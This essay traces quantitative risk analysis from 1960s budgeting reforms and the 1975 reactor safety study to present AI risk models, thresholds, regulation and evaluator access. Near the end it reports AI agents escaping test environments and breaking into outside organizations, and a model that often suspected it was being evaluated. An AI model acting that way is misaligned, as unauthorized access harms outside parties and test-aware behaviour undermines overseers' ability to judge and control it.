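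He also argued that agencies could adjust their studies to get the answer they wanted, for example by adding the value of recreation or by choosing a convenient discount rate, the annual rate at which an analyst marks down future benefits. Suppose a dam costs $100 million and yields $6 million a year forever. At a discount rate of 3 percent the benefits are worth $200 million, and at 8 percent they are worth $75 million. The choice of rate therefore determines whether the dam appears worth building, and few members of Congress would think to question the rate.

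Wildavsky claimed that nobody could do PPBS because nobody knew how. White (1971) replied in *The Impact of Management Science on Political Decision Making* that this was inaccurate and trivial, since the Pentagon, several large corporations and a few civilian agencies had been doing it before 1965. That reply was inadequate, because success in comparing bombers with submarines gave no one a method for comparing a preschool with a dam.

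White had a better answer to the argument about comparing people's gains. A government that gives its last dollar to a supersonic airliner instead of the antipoverty office has implicitly compared the gains of the people each would help. White accepted that analysis could not make such choices for politicians: "although it changes the argument, it does not replace politics."

Charles Schultze, who directed the Budget Bureau when Johnson introduced the system, took a similar position in his 1968 book *The Politics and Economics of Public Spending*. He agreed that politicians made budgets by bargaining, and he did not expect analysts to take over. He wanted analysts to join the bargaining as "partisan efficiency advocates", arguing for effective programs while other participants argued for their districts or agencies. A good study could also show which disagreements were about facts, so that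 the bargainers could concentrate on those about values.

Much therefore depends on how an analyst presents the results. In the water example, an analyst who reports only that the farm project is worth $2 million more has chosen on behalf of Congress. If he also reports who gains from each project, and how strongly Congress would have to favor the villagers to reverse the ranking, the bargaining is better informed. But the Budget Bureau could not ensure that agencies included this information. Schlesinger, who supported systems analysis, shared some of Wildavsky's worry. He pointed out that a wilderness cannot be partly developed and remain a wilderness, so an analyst who looks for the most efficient mix of uses has already decided against preserving it.

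White was less worried about misuse. When he asked analysts in one civilian agency about bad studies, they said that other analysts would expose such work, and he noted that Wildavsky had learned about the tricks from this kind of professional criticism. But this safeguard had limits. Critics exposed the assumption in the Marble Canyon figures, and the Bureau still did not have to recalculate.

Criticism of a study's methods could also be selective. The Westinghouse Learning Corporation measured whether Head Start, a preschool program for poor children, had lasting effects on their learning and motivation, and found few. Many people then attacked its methods, but according to White, these critics had said nothing when a few earlier studies used the same measures and found lasting effects. This suggests that many of them were mainly defending the program, though their criticisms of the methods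 may still have been right.

Another critic, the political scientist Charles Lindblom, thought governments decided more sensibly by comparing a few small changes to existing policy than by trying to consider everything at once. White replied that farm subsidies, urban renewal and the Vietnam War had all grown by small steps. He thought officials should use comprehensive analysis as a checklist for finding what they had left out, a much more modest aim than the one Lindblom attacked.

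### Senator Jackson's inquiry

Congress began its own examination in August 1967, when Senator Henry Jackson of Washington opened hearings on PPBS in national security before the Subcommittee on National Security and International Operations. Schultze was the only witness in the first volume, *Planning-programming-budgeting* (1967). The subcommittee also commissioned a memorandum from Schlesinger, *Uses and Abuses of Analysis* (1968), and heard Elmer Staats, the head of GAO, whose testimony appeared as *Perspective on Planning-Programming-Budgeting*.

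Jackson doubted that the Pentagon's methods would work in foreign affairs. At the 1968 hearing, he said that weapons take years to build and many of the relevant facts are measurable, while a diplomat has to respond quickly to events nobody planned for. He warned that looking for numbers to replace judgments of quality could produce irrelevant paperwork and, worse, distort the issues. He also saw that PPBS might change who held power, and asked whether it would give the Secretary of State more control over AID and other agencies, and whether Congress wanted that.

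*If Congress doesn’t make multi-billion dollar weapon decisions, who should?* (Acquisition Talk, 2021) quotes Senator Karl Mundt of South Dakota complaining about what the system did to Congress. Mundt said the Pentagon used to present a united front and ask for a sum of money, and Congress decided how much to give. Now Congress had to choose between competing defense systems, although "we are not the experts in defense". McNamara's figures gave legislators more to decide, but a senator who could not check the calculations would have to trust somebody else's experts rather than use his own judgment.

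Havens's history suggests that legislators had some reason for their suspicion. Until the 1970s, he wrote, most efforts to improve budget information came from the executive branch and were designed largely to help the President direct the agencies and persuade Congress to adopt his proposals. The Navy had responded to a similar disadvantage by hiring its own analysts. Congress did much the same in the Congressional Budget Act of 1974, which created the Congressional Budget Office and required five-year projections of the results of congressional decisions. Havens saw a strong resemblance to PPBS.

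### The end of the requirement

In June 1971 the Office of Management and Budget, which had replaced the Budget Bureau the year before, told agencies that they no longer had to submit program memoranda, special studies, or multi-year program and financial plans with their budgets. The Pentagon kept its own system. Few civilian agencies had come to rely on these documents to make decisions, so most could stop writing them without changing how they set their budgets.

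Some PPBS practices continued after the paperwork requirements ended. Havens observed that budget officers had found it useful to ask about costs, benefits, alternatives and future effects, and began doing so in their ordinary reviews. He thought PPBS became effective partly because people stopped treating it as special. He was describing his own colleagues and gave no measurements, but his explanation is plausible because the budget officers were now asking the questions themselves and could use the answers.

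Later governments tried again to connect spending with results. GAO's *Performance Budgeting* (1997) described a 1993 law on measuring agencies' performance as the latest event in an almost fifty-year cycle of such attempts.

Many departments also kept the policy analysis offices they had built up to carry out Johnson's order. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, for example, kept its assistant secretary for planning and evaluation, and its successor department had one for decades. These offices could study a question when a secretary had a decision to make, instead of writing memoranda on every program to meet the Budget Bureau's deadlines.

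## The 1975 reactor safety study and the withdrawal of its summary

Most civilian agencies took up systems analysis in the 1960s because President Johnson told them to. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted a calculation for its own reasons. It could estimate how many people a severe reactor accident might kill, but not how unlikely such an accident was. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, estimated both. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, published the study and presented it as evidence that reactors were safe. The NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979, and the Three Mile Island accident two months later revived interest in the study's method.

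### Why the AEC wanted a number

In 1957 an AEC laboratory estimated that a worst-case reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Experts guessed that the chance of such an accident was about one in a million per reactor per year, but the AEC admitted that nobody knew the actual chance. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), by the NRC's historian, describes how opponents of nuclear power seized on the estimated deaths. A 1965 update produced even worse figures because reactors had grown, and the AEC did not publish it. One contractor estimated that a major accident might happen once in 500 years of reactor operation, or twice a year if the country built 1,000 reactors. Another estimate ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's staff considered these estimates useless.

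Until the mid-1960s the AEC could argue that the containment building around a reactor would hold in the radioactivity whatever else failed. Then its advisers realized that a large reactor's core might melt through its steel vessel and breach the building. The AEC now had to argue that a meltdown was extremely unlikely, but experts disagreed about such probabilities. General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down in an emergency at less than one in 400 trillion. The AEC's staff thought one in 1,000 was more realistic, and its adviser Stephen Hanauer complained of "fake probabilities".

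By 1972 the AEC was also losing authority. A federal court had ordered it to consider more hazards in its environmental reviews, the new Environmental Protection Agency wanted it to justify leaving out the worst accidents, and some members of Congress wanted to break it up. The AEC recruited an outsider, Norman Rasmussen of MIT, to direct a new study. James Schlesinger, the AEC's chairman, had earlier criticized its calculations about uranium enrichment. He told industry leaders that the study would put the 1957 figures in perspective.

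Other officials wanted different things from the study. Commissioner James Ramey, a strong supporter of nuclear power, added a comparison with everyday dangers such as cars and elevators, which later became the summary. Saul Levine, the AEC official who ran the project day to day, wanted a tool for settling technical disputes and improving regulation. The study took about 60 people three years and cost the government $4 million. Rasmussen reported directly to the commissioners, but most of his team worked at AEC headquarters. In September 1973, long before the team finished, he told Congress that he expected the results to be "fairly favorable".

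### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. At each safety system it splits into two branches, one for success and one for failure. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of a reactor's operation, and either of two emergency systems can keep the core from melting. If each system fails once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, both fail in one of every 10,000 pipe breaks. A pipe break would therefore lead to a meltdown once in 10 million years of operation.

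Analysts seldom have enough records of an entire system failing to know how often it fails, so they use a fault tree, which starts with the failure and works backward to its possible causes. In the study's example, emergency equipment loses power if it loses either the alternating current that drives it or the direct current that controls it. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of failing, analysts add the two chances to get about a two in 1,000 chance of losing power. But alternating current fails only if the plant loses both the outside grid and its own diesel generators, so they multiply those chances. They continue down the tree to pumps, switches and human mistakes for which they have data or can make a reasonable estimate.

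Multiplying the systems' failure rates gives the wrong answer if one cause can disable both systems at once. Suppose that once in 1,000 pipe breaks, a fire or a common manufacturing defect disables both emergency systems. Each system still fails once in 100 attempts overall, so causes that affect it alone account for about nine failures in 1,000. The chance that both fail is roughly 0.001 + 0.009², or one in 925, instead of the one in 10,000 found by multiplying.

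| Emergency systems | Meltdown frequency if failures are independent | Meltdown frequency with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 in 10 million per year | about 1 in 925,000 per year |
| Three | 1 in 1 billion per year | about 1 in 1 million per year |

If an analyst overlooks a shared cause of failure, adding a third system seems to make the plant a hundred times safer when it actually makes almost no difference. Rasmussen's team knew about these common-cause failures and spent much of its effort looking for them, but the plant was too complex for the team to examine every possible combination of failures.

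### The result and the reassurance

The team estimated that a reactor's core would melt once in 20,000 years of operation. With 100 reactors, the number the AEC expected by about 1980, that meant a one in 200 chance of a meltdown somewhere in the country each year. This was much higher than the one in a million officials had usually assumed. The largest contributions came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, rather than the large pipe breaks regulators had concentrated on. Wellock writes that the results surprised even Rasmussen. The AEC had hoped for good publicity, but the team evidently had not just worked backward from the answer the AEC wanted.

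The team also found that most meltdowns would kill nobody outside the plant, and the summary emphasized deaths:

| Cause of death | Average person's chance per year |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 1 in 4,000 |
| Falls | 1 in 10,000 |
| Air travel | 1 in 100,000 |
| Lightning | 1 in 2 million |
| Accidents at 100 reactors | 1 in 5 billion |

People living near the plants thus appeared more than a million times less likely to die in a reactor accident than in a car crash. The summary also said that 100 reactors were no more likely to kill 1,000 people in one accident than a meteor was.

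These comparisons counted only deaths soon after an accident. An accident with a one in a million chance per reactor per year would cause fewer than ten such deaths, but the summary's table of long-term effects listed 170 extra cancers a year for such an accident, or about 5,100 if that rate lasted thirty years. The evidence was also unequal, because officials had counted the road deaths, while the reactor deaths came from a long calculation about a kind of accident that had never happened.

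The summary did caution, in notes under its graphs, that the accident probabilities might be five times too high or too low, and it left society to decide how much risk was acceptable. The NRC's press release called the report "soundly based and impressive" and its estimate of the risk "objective and meaningful".

### The Lewis committee

Both sides produced counter-analyses. The Union of Concerned Scientists challenged the NRC's position in *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977). The Electric Power Research Institute, which worked for the utilities, published its own reviews, and *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the study's numbers were probably quite pessimistic. Representative Morris Udall, whose House committee dealt with nuclear energy, had particular misgivings about the summary. In response, the NRC set up a review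 group in July 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis, who had led the work reported in the American Physical Society's *Nuclear reactor safety*.

The group's seven members included critics of the study, defenders of it, and people who had taken no part in the dispute. It heard testimony for a year from the NRC, the industry and concerned citizens. This gave it a better claim to fairness than the Operations Research Society's inquiry into missile defense, whose main targets had refused to participate.

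Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged event trees and fault trees to be sound methods and recommended that the NRC use them more. They could not say whether the estimated chance of a meltdown was too high or too low, but they were certain that the 1975 study team had understated the uncertainty. Lewis made the same distinction on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, and said he thought Rasmussen agreed.

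In its worst calculation, the team estimated the chance that three neighboring control rods, which shut down a reactor, would all fail to go in. If a single rod fails once in 10,000 times and the failures are independent, the chance is one in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred involves all the rods, the chance is one in a million. The team multiplied these two figures and took the square root, which gave one in a billion. An ordinary average gives about one in two million, or 500 times as high. No evidence favored the square root, and Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They thought the NRC's staff had hurt the agency by stubbornly defending the procedure.

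A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 had exposed other weaknesses. It disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent, but whose cables had not been kept apart as the rules required. After five and a half hours the operators lost the last four valves they needed to keep the pressure low, and the only pump still supplying water was too small to supply enough in the long term. They repaired the valves in time.

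Rasmussen's team had not identified fire as an important cause of accidents. In an appendix, it calculated that the Browns Ferry fire had a one in 300 chance of leading to a meltdown. Part of that calculation treated the failure of the four valves as a random event that had a 63 percent chance of happening sooner than it did. The valves had actually failed because they ran out of compressed air after heavy use. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the same reasoning would give a car that had just gone 250 miles on a tank of gas a 15 percent chance of going 500 on the next. They also noted that the operators had saved the reactor by improvising, something the main study gave almost no credit for. The team had therefore left out some dangers and some protections, and nobody knew which omissions mattered more.

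By 1978 the largest American reactors had operated for about 300 reactor-years without a meltdown, but that record was too short to show whether the rate was as low as one in 20,000 per reactor-year. Even if the true rate had been one in 100, there would have been a 5 percent chance of seeing no meltdowns. One member of the group, Frank von Hippel of Princeton, doubted that analysts could ever use the method to show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone could prove.

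The group was equally critical of how the team and the NRC had handled the study. Readers could hardly follow a calculation through the report, which was nearly a foot thick, and the team had ignored or evaded some good criticisms of its draft. The summary was "a poor description of the contents" and had lent itself to misuse. The NRC had publicized the least certain part of the study but had not adjusted its research and rules enough to the most useful part, the findings about small leaks and human error.

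### The withdrawal and Three Mile Island

On January 18, 1979, NRC chairman Hendrie sent Congress a new policy statement (Hendrie, 1979). In it, the NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary and said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. It also admitted that the outside review had been inadequate and ordered its staff to send the Lewis report to everyone known to have received the study.

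The NRC still let its staff use risk assessment to compare designs or rank possible accidents, but the study's probabilities could not be the main basis for any regulatory decision. This distinction was sensible, because if an analyst overestimates the failure rate of every pump by the same factor, the total will be wrong but the ranking of two designs may still be right. The staff also had to check whether past licensing decisions had relied too heavily on the study. Wellock's short history for the NRC, *The Reactor Safety Study*, quotes an official who recalled that the agency's decision had "a chilling effect on the staff".

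On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The study had identified this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error, as a major danger. The containment building held and little radioactivity reached the public, which was also consistent with the team's view that most meltdowns would do limited harm outside the plant.

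The accident did not confirm the figure of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years. If American reactors had operated for 500 reactor-years by then, the chance of a meltdown at that rate would have been only about 2.5 percent. One accident is too little evidence to establish a different rate, but it gave no reason to restore confidence in the old one. It also gave the NRC a strong reason to take the study's list of weak points seriously.

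### How the method regained its standing

Commissions that investigated the accident called for more use of risk assessment. By 1982 the NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, considered it important for licensing reviews, new designs and deciding what to inspect. Wellock thinks it helped that analysts no longer had to prove that reactors were the safest technology.

In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals that defined acceptable risk, a question Rasmussen's team had left to society. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to nearby residents' risk of accidental death, and a plant's operation should add no more than 0.1 percent to their risk of dying from cancer. The 1975 study put the risk of death from all accidents at one in 1,600 per year, which would make the first goal's limit about one in 1.6 million per year. The NRC used the goals to judge whether its rules were strict enough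 overall and did not make each plant prove that it met them, so a reactor could not be licensed or closed on the basis of a disputed estimate alone.

The 1975 team had studied one plant in Virginia and one in Pennsylvania and applied the results to 100 reactors. From 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked owners to look for weaknesses in each plant, and they submitted their assessments during the 1990s. The NRC also published a draft study of five plants in 1987, had outside panels review it, and revised it substantially before issuing the final version in 1990. In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC told its staff to use risk assessment more widely, as far as the methods and data allowed, but to keep the existing engineering rules, including the requirement for several layers of protection. The NRC still combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgment, so the barriers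 required by the rules may still stop an accident that the analysts overlooked.

Some of this improvement had to wait for operating data. A hundred reactors add 100 reactor-years of experience every year, and plants repeatedly test the same kinds of pumps, valves and generators. As this data accumulated, analysts could replace failure rates borrowed from other industries with rates from reactors. AI developers have no comparable record to put into their risk models. Even in nuclear power, more data did not end the arguments. The Union of Concerned Scientists later complained that plant assessments assumed workers made far fewer mistakes than operating experience showed.

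The damage to the study's reputation came largely from choices the AEC and the NRC could have made differently in 1975. The team could have separated measured failure rates from guesses, given wider uncertainty ranges and answered its critics properly. The NRC could have published a summary that matched the report, and acted sooner on the report's findings about small leaks.

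## AI risk estimates in disputes between companies and regulators

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was criticized for publishing a probability in 1975 with more confidence than was justified. AI companies have mostly avoided publishing probabilities. In their safety frameworks, they promise to test their models and restrict dangerous ones, but usually based on what a model can do rather than how likely it is to cause harm. European and Californian law now requires the largest companies to assess severe risks but lets them choose how. A company and a regulator can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same test results, with no agreed calculation to settle the dispute.

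### Thresholds without probabilities

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyberattack thresholds that companies had published by 2025. Most describe a capability, and several use the word "uplift", meaning the extra help an AI model gives an attacker.

| Company | A capability that triggers extra safeguards |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automating a whole cyber operation against reasonably well-defended targets |
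| Amazon | Giving a moderately skilled person "material uplift" in finding and exploiting valuable new vulnerabilities |
| Google DeepMind | Giving "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Finding and exploiting flaws in popular software that expert teams would need a month or more to find |
| Magic | Cutting an expert attacker's cost of finding new vulnerabilities at least tenfold |

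Meta's and Magic's thresholds contain numbers that an outsider could try to check. So did an early version of OpenAI's framework, which suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of someone carrying out key cyber tasks. OpenAI later dropped this measure, and Jackson and colleagues could not determine why. Words like "material" and "sufficient" leave the decision to whoever interprets them, normally the company.

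It makes sense to base thresholds on capabilities because a company can test what its model does before releasing it, but can't observe next year's criminals or their victims' defenses. The drawback is that a capability is only a source of risk, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues. Suppose a model passes a capability threshold, and the company adds a filter that prevents 90 percent of the damage. If criminals would otherwise have used the model to cause $50 million of damage a year, $5 million remains, which many people would accept, but if they would have caused $50 billion, $5 billion remains. The model passed the same threshold in both cases, so the threshold can't be used to judge whether the filter is good enough.

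### What companies must assess and disclose

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models. These companies must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect their models against intruders, and test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation.

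The code asks companies to model these risks and estimate their size using "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, points out that the code does not define these methods and that specialists do not agree on what they are. Each company chooses its own method and sets the level of risk it will accept, and reports its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

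The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office started with the mildest of its powers. On August 24, 2026, it sent AI companies its first formal requests for information, with extra questions about Article 55 for those with the most advanced models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

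The companies asked reportedly included OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had judged them insufficient. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, the Act would not apply at the stage when companies often first see dangerous behavior, even if a test harms outsiders.

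The AI Office also needs people who can check what the companies send. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publicity than European law does. Large developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, while the maximum European fine for a company with $50 billion in annual sales would be $1.5 billion.

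California's definition specifies the size of the harm but not its probability. A 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 billion loss equals an expected loss of $10 million a year, and a 20 percent chance equals $200 million. A company could describe either as a risk it had assessed and found acceptable.

### From test scores to yearly losses

Murray and colleagues, most of them at the research organization SaferAI, propose a way to supply the missing numbers. It has six steps:

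1. Choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of what AI models can do, usually scores on standard tests.
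5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the answers by simulation into a range of yearly losses.

The third step relies on historical records and expert review. To check whether the review was more than a formality, the team altered three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and crude errors are easier to spot than subtle ones.

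*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The indicators were two sets of 40 hacking tasks each. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. These experts estimated ten quantities for one scenario, in which a criminal gang breaks into a small company, steals its data and locks its computers for ransom. For each quantity, they had to imagine a model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty and no harder ones, then give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They repeated this for five levels of difficulty, which meant 50 sets of estimates each. They then discussed their answers and revised them.

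This was too slow to repeat for every scenario, so the researchers also used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts. The simulated experts produced the results for all nine scenarios, and one human expert checked their figures for implausible values. In seven scenarios, expected losses were higher when attackers had the best AI of late 2025 than when they did not.

In the ransom scenario, the risk estimate depended heavily on who made it. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times that of the simulated experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. These differences multiply, which helps explain the gap in the total.

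In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransom attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts' rationale was that clumsy AI tools might hinder a skilled attacker, which is possible. But their ranges were also much narrower than those the researchers had used for the world without AI, and so excluded some of the rare, very large losses that raise an average. At least part of the apparent reduction therefore came from the estimation method.

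Murray and colleagues currently recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that others could find the errors, and they described the weaknesses at length.

### What the calculations leave out

Many of the weaknesses come from missing data. Criminals don't publish their failures, and companies often conceal attacks to protect their reputations, so nobody has good records of how often each step of an attack succeeds. The workshop participants also doubted that more detail would help. A risk model with ten quantities has 45 pairs that might depend on each other, and most analysts assume that all the quantities are independent.

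Assuming that the number of attackers is independent of their success rate can hide a lot of risk. Suppose AI is equally likely to be of little use to criminals, so that 10 of them attack with a 1 percent success rate, or of great use, so that 100 attack with a 10 percent success rate. The expected number of successful attacks is about five. An analyst who averages the two quantities separately gets 55 attackers and a 5.5 percent success rate, or about three successful attacks. Murray and colleagues' method makes each step of an attack depend on the one before, but it does not link the number of attackers to their chance of success.

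No one can check the final figure against experience, because the catastrophes that worry AI regulators have not happened and the purpose of the estimate is to prevent them. An insurer, by contrast, can compare a flood estimate with a century of floods. Simulated experts also pose a problem because they are AI systems estimating the dangers of AI systems. If their judgment is biased, running more of them may only repeat the bias.

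A more basic objection is that a total probability of harm means little when nobody can list the harms. Engineers who drew fault trees for reactors knew the reactor's parts and purpose. Jackson and colleagues note that older methods of this kind assume analysts can identify most failures in advance, while a general-purpose AI model works in open-ended settings and may fail in ways nobody has described. Suppose a company examines three scenarios and finds a combined chance of catastrophe of 0.3 percent a year. That estimate is nearly right if the scenarios it missed add 0.1 percent but far too low if they add 5 percent, and nothing in the calculation shows which is the case.

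The workshop participants drew the narrower conclusion that an estimate covering only some scenarios is a lower bound on a model's total risk, if the figures for those scenarios are sound. Such an estimate can show that a model exceeds a risk limit, but not that it is below the limit. A regulator could therefore use the estimate to justify a restriction more easily than a company could use it to justify a release.

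The objection also applies to capability thresholds, because whoever chooses which capabilities to test will leave out the dangers that nobody has thought of. This seems to me the best reply to anyone who would abandon numerical risk estimates and keep the thresholds.

Nuclear regulators required several layers of protection regardless of the calculated risk, because the calculations might have missed some accidents. Some AI risk researchers want a similar combination of absolute limits for the worst outcomes and probabilities for the rest.

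### A dispute over a $100 million limit

Suppose a law forbids the release of any model that adds more than $100 million a year to the damage from a certain kind of cyberattack. The added damage is the number of attempts per year, times the rise in their success rate, times the damage per successful attack. The regulator expects 50 attempts, a rise of 3 percentage points and $100 million in damage per success, for a total of $150 million a year. The company expects 20 attempts, a rise of 1 percentage point and $50 million in damage per success, for a total of $10 million a year.

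None of these inputs is absurd, and the two sides differ by at most a factor of three on any of them. The table shows the result if the company wins the argument over only one input.

| Inputs | Attempts | Rise in success rate | Damage per success | Added yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the regulator's | 50 | 3 points | $100 million | $150 million |
| Company's attempts | 20 | 3 points | $100 million | $60 million |
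| Company's success rate | 50 | 1 point | $100 million | $50 million |
| Company's damage | 50 | 3 points | $50 million | $75 million |
| All the company's | 20 | 1 point | $50 million | $10 million |

The company can release the model if it wins any one of the three arguments with the regulator. If the limit were $40 million, it would need to win at least two.

The formula also favors the company because it leaves out attackers who would not have tried without AI. Suppose attackers would make 40 attempts a year without the model, with a 10 percent success rate, and make 50 with it, with a 13 percent success rate. If each successful attack causes $100 million in damage, expected annual losses rise from $400 million to $650 million. The increase is $250 million, but the formula gives $150 million.

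A company can get the same result by changing the baseline. Suppose attackers succeed 10 percent of the time without AI, 12 percent with the models already on sale, and 13 percent with the new one. On the regulator's other figures, the new model adds $150 million compared with no AI, but only $50 million compared with existing models. If five successive releases each add one point, each passes the test, but together they add $250 million. Jackson and colleagues found that most company frameworks compare new models with existing ones, and warned that this could gradually make intolerable risks seem normal.

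The company's baseline is still the right one for some decisions, such as whether a regulator should allow a single release. That decision depends on how much risk the release adds, and if criminals can already download an equally capable model, blocking another one prevents little harm. A legislature deciding how much to spend on defenses needs to know the total risk.

The burden of proof can decide a dispute even when both sides accept the same risk estimate. Suppose they agree that there is a 30 percent chance that a model's true loss exceeds the $100 million limit. The company can release the model if the regulator must show that it probably breaks the limit, but not if the company must show with 95 percent confidence that it is within the limit.

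American aviation rules require manufacturers to show that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers can support this claim with parts tests and long operating records. AI companies have no comparable records, so an equally strict rule might block every advanced model, including harmless ones. Some workshop participants suggested requiring companies to produce the basic risk model and having outside evaluators challenge it using their own information.

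### Who controls the evidence

Outside evaluators depend on access that companies grant largely on their own terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

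OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These are substantial concessions by companies that could have kept everyone out. But a bank, unlike these companies, cannot choose its examiner or negotiate what the examiner may look at. A delay can also matter as much as a veto. If a company plans to release a model in three weeks, a critical report that appears in six comes too late to affect the decision.

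Outsiders find redactions harder to judge. A company has good reasons to remove details that would help an attacker. But in the $100 million dispute, its records of attempted misuse might be the best evidence of how many attacks to expect. If it removes that number, readers can see the conclusion but can't recalculate it. The workshop participants favored sharing the broad findings of risk models widely, but giving the detailed scenarios, figures and structural components only to trusted technical bodies. They also thought no organization should sell services to a developer and later audit it.

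Even full access to a model may not reveal how it behaves when nobody is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. It reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

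A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave exactly as it would otherwise, but the evaluator can't be sure. If 1,000 tests produce no dangerous behavior, an evaluator can normally be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 0.3 percent. But if the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, only the 40 cases without suspicion are informative, and the same confidence supports only a rate below about 7 percent. That assumption is pessimistic, but more tests of the same kind would not refute it. Anthropic acknowledged that the model's suspicion makes its behavior in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

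A model may behave differently when it treats a situation as a test, and either side in a dispute can use this possibility. A regulator can discount good results by arguing that the model behaved well only because it was being tested, and a company can argue that a model misbehaved only because it treated the situation as an exercise. Evaluators can get some independent evidence from records of real use, but the companies hold those records.

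### Warnings as evidence in court

Two lawsuits in November 2026 gave companies a new reason to be careful about what they write down. Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed one of them on November 12 against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

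Four days later, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had called a "warning shot". The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

A company's risk estimates can become evidence that it could foresee a harm. An employee's memo estimating a $150 million loss helps the company decide whether to add safeguards. But if the company releases the model anyway and an attack follows, the same memo may help a plaintiff show that the company knew of the risk. A memo saying that the model "does not provide meaningful uplift" would give the plaintiff much less to quote, so employees may be tempted to avoid numbers. The Atomic Energy Commission faced a similar temptation in 1965, when it kept its worsening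 accident estimates unpublished.

There is no evidence yet that the lawsuits have changed what companies write. Companies also have reasons to keep assessing risks, because the EU and California require it and a company that avoided studying an obvious danger might look worse in court than one that studied it and acted. They are more likely to make their assessments vaguer than to stop producing them. The two suits also differ, because a chief executive's general warning about risks to humanity is not an estimate for a particular product. Companies have made such warnings in public for years, partly to influence policy.

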